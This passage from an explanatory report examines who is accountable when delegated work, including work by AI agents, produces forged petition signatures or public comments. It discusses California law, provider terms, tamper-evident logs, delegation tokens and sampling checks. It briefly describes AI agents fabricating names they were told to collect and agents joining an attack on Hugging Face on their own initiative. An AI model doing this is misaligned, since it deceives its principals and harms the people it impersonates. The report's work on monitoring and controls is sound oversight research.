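AB 316 removes a defence but doesn't create a new duty. Defendants can still dispute whether the system caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and whether somebody else was at fault. The argument behind Matthias's responsibility gap may therefore return as an argument about foreseeability. The marketing company can't plead that its agent invented the names autonomously, but it can plead, at least the first time, that nobody could have predicted this. Foreseeability is also a central allegation in California's suit against OpenAI.

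Another California law, SB 1159, deals directly with public comments. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it will probably take effect in January 2027, the usual date for laws signed that year. The final text (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026) excludes AI systems from terms such as "person" and "member of the public" in seven state laws on public records, open meetings, rulemaking and the environment. People may still use AI for their own comments, as long as they send roughly as many as a person ordinarily would.

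This part may change little. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of an earlier draft, observed that no government agency was treating AI systems as people. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the draft. They argued that it could discourage real people from taking part while doing little about fraud. Officials might have to question commenters to find out who had used AI, and a reporter who used it to request records from many agencies might be refused.

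The objection about fraud is now partly out of date. The committee proposed an amendment, now law, that prohibits knowingly using AI "to falsely represent that a natural person" contacted a government agency. A vendor that has an AI agent write comments under the names of people who never agreed to them will break this rule. But the new section includes no penalty, so it is unclear what would happen to the vendor.

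The ban also covers only fraud that involves AI. LCX, which needed no AI, would not have violated it. The vendor for the Southern California campaign says the campaign did not use AI. If that is true, the ban would not apply to anyone who forged emails in it either. Oakland Privacy had pointed out that mass comments can be fraudulent with or without AI.

The word "knowingly" creates a further gap. Suppose the marketing company tells its AI agent to collect 100,000 comments from real people, and the agent makes up most of them. The company has used AI and the comments are false, but it didn't know they were false. AB 316 doesn't help the prosecutor, because the company's defence is that it lacked the knowledge the offence requires, not that the machine acted autonomously. The prosecutor would have to prove that the company had learned what the agent was doing, or perhaps that it had been wilfully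 blind.

### What the terms of service provide

Contracts also affect who ends up paying. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents from nine providers of AI coding tools, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and GitHub. The providers generally gave users the rights to the tools' output and made them responsible for checking it.

Replit, Cursor and JetBrains went further and required users to *indemnify* them, that is, to cover certain losses and legal claims arising from their use of the product. Anthropic's consumer terms limited its total liability to the amount the user had paid or $100, whichever was greater. OpenAI promised some business customers protection against claims over the system's output, but not if they had disabled or ignored its safety features.

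A marketing company can ask a human vendor to promise that the work is honest and to pay compensation if it isn't. Terms like these for an AI tool instead require promises from the company and protect the provider. If the company has paid $240 for an agent that forges 80,000 names, a liability cap like Anthropic's would limit the company's claim against the provider to $240.

These terms bind only the parties to the contract. A person whose name the agent forged never agreed to them and can still try to sue the provider. But if the user has agreed to indemnify the provider for such a claim, the provider can try to recover what it pays from the user. That may leave the provider with too little reason to fix the product, particularly if it has many small customers who each discover the same fault.

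Treude thinks this division of responsibility made sense when a programmer reviewed every suggestion before using it. It fits less well when an agent plans and carries out many steps with little supervision, because the contracts treat everything the agent does as the user's own use of the product. The user is then responsible even for faults the provider could have found by testing.

The documents covered coding tools, and the providers may have revised them since the researchers last consulted them in February 2026. Large customers can also negotiate better terms, but a small marketing company that signs up online will usually have to accept what the provider offers.

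## How to trace and check work along a chain

Liability rules do little good if nobody discovers the forgery or can find out who committed it. A principal can check who did the work, how they did it, and whether the result is real. For the sugar-tax petition, that means finding out which company collected the signatures, whether it spoke to people or copied a list, and whether the people named agreed to sign.

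The answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Signatures can be real or forged whether or not the vendor or subcontractor that collected them was approved. A canvasser can follow the approved script and still bring back a sheet signed with a fictional character's name.

| Question | Evidence that helps | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work? | A signed record of every hand-over | An approved firm that cheats |
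| How did they do it? | Recordings, access logs, unannounced visits | Work that nobody recorded |
| Is the result real? | Asking people whom the checker picked | People who don't reply or don't remember |

Suppose the vendor certifies that it obtained all 100,000 signatures lawfully from real people. The certificate doesn't establish who collected the signatures, since the vendor may have passed the job on, or how they were collected. It also isn't evidence that the signatures are real, because a forger would write the same thing.

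Tomašev and colleagues distinguish between monitoring an outcome and monitoring the process that led to it. Monitoring the process takes more resources, but they consider it essential when a task is long or critical, or when the method matters as much as the result. The petition is an example, because a copied name looks the same as a real signer's in the finished file.

### What to record at each hand-over

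A *provenance record* is a record of who delegated what to whom, with what authority and limits, and what was then done. The entry for the last hand-over in the petition might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Parties | Marketing company to vendor, on behalf of the soft-drink company |
| Target | 100,000 signatures by 1 June |
| Limit, in the sponsor's own words | Real people only, who have read the petition |
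| Authority | May approach the public in the sponsor's name; may not hire anyone else; ends on 1 June |
| Payment | 40 cents a signature |
| Work done | When and how each person agreed |
| Checks | Who checked, what they compared, and what they found |

The record should include the price because anyone who knew what canvassing costs could have seen from it that the job was impossible. The last entry needs detail too. In the net neutrality campaign, according to Ralph Reed's lawyer, vendors gave assurances that they had checked the names against public databases. If the record said only "verified", readers could not tell that this check had nothing to do with consent.

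A long record can still be useless if it leaves out the fact an auditor needs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that records an AI agent's request to a database but omits what the agent asked for and what it received. The paper allows three verdicts when an auditor compares a record with a rule: the agent complied, it broke the rule, or the record can't settle the matter. If a rule depends on a fact missing from the record, only the third verdict is possible. For example, a vendor could log a million uploads, but an auditor couldn't tell whether the signers had agreed if the log held no evidence of their agreement.

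The parties must also be unable to rewrite the record later. Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels, starting with a log that anyone can edit unnoticed. At the second level, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At the third, the log is *hash-chained*, meaning each entry contains a short code computed from the previous entry. If someone alters an entry, it no longer matches the code stored in the next one. At the highest level, digital signatures let outsiders verify the log without trusting the company that kept it.

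Signing a log after a scandal breaks can't show that nobody edited it earlier. A signature also doesn't make an entry true. If a vendor logs 80,000 conversations that never happened and signs each entry, investigators can trace the false entries to the vendor and detect any later changes to them.

### Measuring how much of a chain a log preserves

Nian and colleagues propose two measures for tracing responsibility. *Attribution completeness* is the share of relevant actions for which a log preserves the whole chain, from whoever performed the action back to the original principal. *Attribution chain depth* is the average number of links an investigator can recover, starting from whoever performed the action and stopping at the first gap.

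If there are n actions, and action i has a true chain of dᵢ links of which the log preserves rᵢ, then completeness is the number of actions with rᵢ = dᵢ, divided by n. Depth is the sum of all the rᵢ, divided by n. Here is an invented log of four actions in the petition chain:

| Action | True chain | Links recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Advocacy firm shortens the limit | Advocacy firm, consultant, sponsor | 3 of 3 |
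| Marketing company sets the price at 40 cents | Marketing company, advocacy firm, consultant, sponsor | 4 of 4 |
| Vendor uploads the signatures | Vendor and all four parties above it | 2 of 5 |
| Vendor copies names from an old list | Vendor and all four parties above it | 1 of 5 |

The log preserves the whole chain for two of the four actions, so completeness is 50%. Depth is (3 + 4 + 2 + 1) ÷ 4, or 2.5 links, while the true chains average 4.25. For the copied names, the sponsor's name might also appear in the log, since its logo is on the petition, but that wouldn't count as a recovered link if the log didn't show who had hired the vendor.

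Depth can mislead when chains differ in length. A log that preserves five links of every ten-link chain has a depth of 5 and a completeness of zero, while one that preserves every link of two-link chains has a depth of only 2. Both measures also give every action equal weight, so an average could easily hide the fact that the worst-documented action in the invented log is the forgery.

Some events have no single chain to trace. When several agents influence one another, Nian and colleagues propose that investigators reconstruct the network of influences instead. Investigators would need to do this for the attack on Hugging Face, because most of the agents joined on their own initiative.

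Keeping good records need not slow AI agents down much. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a program that intercepts an agent's actions before they take effect, decides whether to allow them, and writes a signed log. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to an action, while a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. It blocked all 48 attacks prepared for the test and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. But the log has a serious gap for delegation chains, because it mainly identified the acting agent and its session and recorded the chain above that agent only in part.

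The researchers also tried to identify which agent did what after the logs were gone, using faint statistical patterns placed in each agent's writing beforehand. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. With every agent's identity removed, its success rate was only about 21% to 24%. Members of the same research group built all the tools behind these results, and they have not yet fully audited a working system.

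### Accepting liability or asking again

No one can reasonably expect a sponsor to inspect every firm or AI agent far down a chain. Tomašev and colleagues propose *liability firebreaks*, points in a chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens below it or stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority.

Suppose there is a firebreak where the advocacy firm hires the marketing company at $1.20 a signature. The firm would keep $1.00 a signature, or $100,000. If it accepts liability at $15 for each forged name, 80,000 forgeries would cost it $1.2 million, so it has a strong reason to ask what the vendor will be paid. If it refuses, it must go back to the soft-drink company, which would learn that another firm is about to take the job for less than a real signature costs. The soft-drink company also has money at stake, so it would have a reason to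 look at the price.

The arrangement fails if the firm that accepts liability can't pay. An insurance policy would help, as would a deposit that the firm loses if it breaks the contract. Tomašev and colleagues suggest such deposits for agents in online markets. An AI agent owns nothing, so a person or company would have to guarantee its promise.

Firebreaks can also produce too many approval requests. If a coordinating agent starts 300 subagents and asks for approval each time, its manager will soon approve every request. Tomašev and colleagues would set stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions. An agent could then draft comments freely but would have to stop for approval before submitting them to a government.

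For routine supervision, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each party check how well the next party in the chain checks the work below it. The consultant would sign a report on the advocacy firm's work, and the sponsor would check whether the consultant had inspected that work properly. This saves the sponsor from monitoring four companies, and the consultant may not have to reveal everything about its supplier. But the sponsor then depends on the consultant's competence, so the researchers would have an outside body certify the consultant's methods.

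They would also narrow permissions at every hand-over, so that an agent passes on only the access needed for the next piece of work. In the petition example, a subagent that fills in a table of signatories would have no access to the old customer list. It could still invent names, but it couldn't copy real ones from the list.

### Proving that somebody gave permission

Records inside a chain don't help an outsider, such as a government website that receives a comment from an AI agent. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose *authenticated delegation*, a way for the website to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that the person has authorised what it is doing.

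The scheme uses three digital tokens, which are small files that a computer can check for forgery. The first identifies the user and comes from a service that already handles logins. The second identifies the AI agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. The third is the delegation token, which the user signs. It refers to the other two and states what the agent may do, and it should have an expiry date or a way for the user to cancel it.

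Suppose Maria wants her AI agent to send one comment on the sugar tax. She logs in, registers the agent and signs a token that permits a single comment before 1 June. The website checks her signature and the date, accepts the comment, and can refuse a second one. A vendor that had only Maria's name and address from a stolen file couldn't sign for her, so the method LCX used against the net neutrality rule would fail.

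How well this works depends on how the login service identifies people. If an email account is enough, a vendor can open thousands of accounts under other people's names. Requiring official identity documents would make faking harder but would exclude some real commenters. Even a valid token would not show that Maria had read anything, since she might have signed it to get a discounted film.

The scheme also needs precise permissions. South and colleagues consider plain-language limits too unreliable to use alone, because an agent may misread a phrase like "sensitive data" or be tricked. They would have a language model translate the user's wishes into strict rules about files and services. The user would then review the rules, and ordinary software would enforce them. Such rules work well for "do not open the customer list" but poorly for "make sure people understand the petition". Users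 who are asked to approve too many things may start granting permission without reading.

Newer proposals address other weaknesses. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called Bounded Agents, which records what has happened in a session and can reject forbidden combinations of actions. Tidying a customer list and uploading a petition are each harmless on their own, but a rule could forbid an agent to upload names that came from the list. *Provable Authority* (2026) sets out a protocol that rechecks an agent's authority at every transaction, against a per-transaction limit and a total limit, then issues a single-use permission. Without the total limit, an agent allowed to spend $1,000 at a time could spend $50,000 in 50 purchases.

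Common login standards were not designed for chains. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that OAuth 2.0, which lets one application use a person's account on another, assumes the person is present to consent and there is only one hand-over. AI agents often act long after the person has left, and one task may involve several services. The paper also reports that companies lack a standard format for recording a delegation chain, and that this is holding back adoption.

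Official guidance is still at an early stage. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, NIST asks how to handle authority that an agent exercises on another's behalf, how to keep tamper-proof logs, and how to tie an agent's actions back to a human's authorisation. The draft doesn't answer these questions or impose any rules. The planned project would produce a practical guide with worked examples, based on existing standards such as OAuth.

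The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a description of a November conference session by Galluzzo (2026), one of the draft's authors. But Booth and colleagues limited the first stage to agents inside an organisation, where the organisation has the most control, and left out external agents from untrusted sources. A vendor's AI agent four hand-overs away from the sponsor would probably be excluded.

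### How many people to ask

Somebody can ask Maria whether she agreed to sign, which even a perfect record of hand-overs can't show. If a share f of the comments is fake and every answered check gives the right result, n randomly chosen checks have a 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ chance of finding at least one fake. If 10% are fake, it takes at least 29 checks to reach a 95% chance (1 − 0.9²⁹ is 95.3%).

Getting answers is harder. The Southern California air district contacted 172 people, and only five replied, or about one in 34.

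| Share of comments that are fake | Answers needed for a 95% chance of finding one | People to contact at the district's reply rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | About 10,300 |
| 5% | 59 | About 2,000 |
| 10% | 29 | About 1,000 |
| 20% | 14 | About 480 |
| 50% | 5 | About 170 |

The district's check was therefore just large enough to detect a campaign in which half the emails were fake, but far too small to measure what share were fake. Three of the five replies (60%) were denials, but with so few replies, the true share could be much lower or higher.

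The range leaves out true shares that would make the result very surprising. If only 14.7% of the people named would disown their emails, the chance of getting three or more denials in five replies is 2.5%. If 94.7% would, the chance of getting three or fewer is also 2.5%. These two figures are the ends of the usual 95% interval. Applied to 20,000 emails, the interval runs from about 3,000 to 19,000.

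Even this wide interval assumes that people who replied were as likely to have been impersonated as people who didn't. Someone who discovers that a stranger has used their name may be angry enough to answer, while someone who sent the email may see no need. Suppose 17 of the 172 emails were fake and 155 were real. If three of the 17 impersonated people and two of the 155 real senders replied, the district would have got the same result with only 10% of the emails fake.

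The bias could also run in the opposite direction. If 155 emails (90%) were fake and many of them gave useless contact details, three replies from that group and two from the 17 real senders would produce the same result. Contacting more people in the same way would narrow the interval but would not remove this bias.

A better method is to choose about 40 people at random and keep trying to reach them by letter, phone and, if necessary, visits. If 29 answered, the checker would have as many answers as 1,000 emails would bring at the district's response rate, with about 11 people unaccounted for instead of 971. The checker should get the phone numbers from an independent source, because a vendor that forges comments could also supply false contact details.

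Even in an honest petition campaign, some signers will deny having signed. If 5% of real signers forget that they signed, a checker who contacts 29 of them has a 77% chance of getting at least one denial. A single denial is therefore a reason to ask more people, but forgetfulness would be a very unlikely explanation for ten. A checker can also look for forensic signs such as copied records and odd submission times, which don't require anyone to reply.

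Takemura reports that in March 2026 the district was considering what its executive officer called a "more aggressive" way to verify the comments, along with a secure portal for future ones. Through a portal, the district could ask people to confirm their comments before officials count them, so it wouldn't have to track people down months later.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A checker can be as unreliable as the vendor if the party it checks also chooses and pays it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the High Court had required the most polluting plants to submit a yearly pollution audit since 1996, but the plants could hire their own private auditors. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

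Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the audit found. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers paid the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

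The researchers also had the colleges repeat some readings at plants under the old rules. The auditors there had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, while the repeat visits found 59% above it. The auditors' readings also bunched suspiciously just under the limit.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' soot and dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
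| Repeat readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. This is strong evidence that the terms of the job, including who hired the firms, affected how truthfully they reported.

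Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator seldom imposed its harshest penalties for small violations but often cut off power to plants far over the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an honest report.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each contributed. Readings rose sharply when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests this helped, although something else might have changed at the same time. Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little, since an auditor could have taken the extra money and kept inventing numbers.

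The same approach could work for public comments. An agency could charge campaigns a small fee for bulk uploads, use the money to pay a randomly chosen checker a fixed amount, and have someone else repeat a fifth of the checker's calls. A sponsor that hires its own checker is in much the same position as a Gujarati factory, because the sponsor wants many comments and can hire a more lenient checker next time.

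### Cost, privacy and unread logs

Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost of the new system at $1,300 a plant and its benefits at $7,300, but warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. Checking a petition can be cheaper. At the $2,000 assumed earlier, checking 100,000 signatures adds two cents to the cost of each. But a vendor that skips checks can underbid one that doesn't, and Tomašev and colleagues expect AI agents to face the same pressure. They would make some checks compulsory for tasks such as payments and handling health data. They also worry that poorer users might not be able to afford well-checked delegation.

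*Privacy* is harder to protect. A record of when and how 100,000 people agreed to a political message is also a list of their political opinions, with contact details. LCX got most of its names from a stolen database, and a detailed provenance record would give thieves another database to steal. A vendor could keep the names encrypted, let an independent checker open only a sample, and delete the rest after a fixed period. Tomašev and colleagues also discuss *zero-knowledge proofs*, which can show mathematically that a statement about some data is true without revealing the data. Such a proof could show that every entry carries a valid signature, but not that the signer understood the petition. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed records can conflict with data protection law but don't offer a worked-out solution.

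A log is useful only if someone is responsible for reading it and knows what to do about a bad entry. Gujarat's regulator skimmed audit reports because it assumed they were inaccurate. Industry went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing in part that the regulator did nothing with them. OpenAI's staff looked into the June alert, but their findings did not reach the leaders who handled the attack on Hugging Face. For the petition, a contract could require the consultant to stop payment if more than four of 29 people deny signing.

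The monitor can also end up taking the blame. Tomašev and colleagues warn against creating moral crumple zones by adding people to a chain merely to absorb liability. They would let low-risk work through uninterrupted and make reviewers give reasons for approving doubtful cases. But a checker might find that 12 of the 29 people who replied denied signing, and be able only to write a memo. The sponsor could then submit the signatures anyway and blame the checker it had hired when the forgeries came out.
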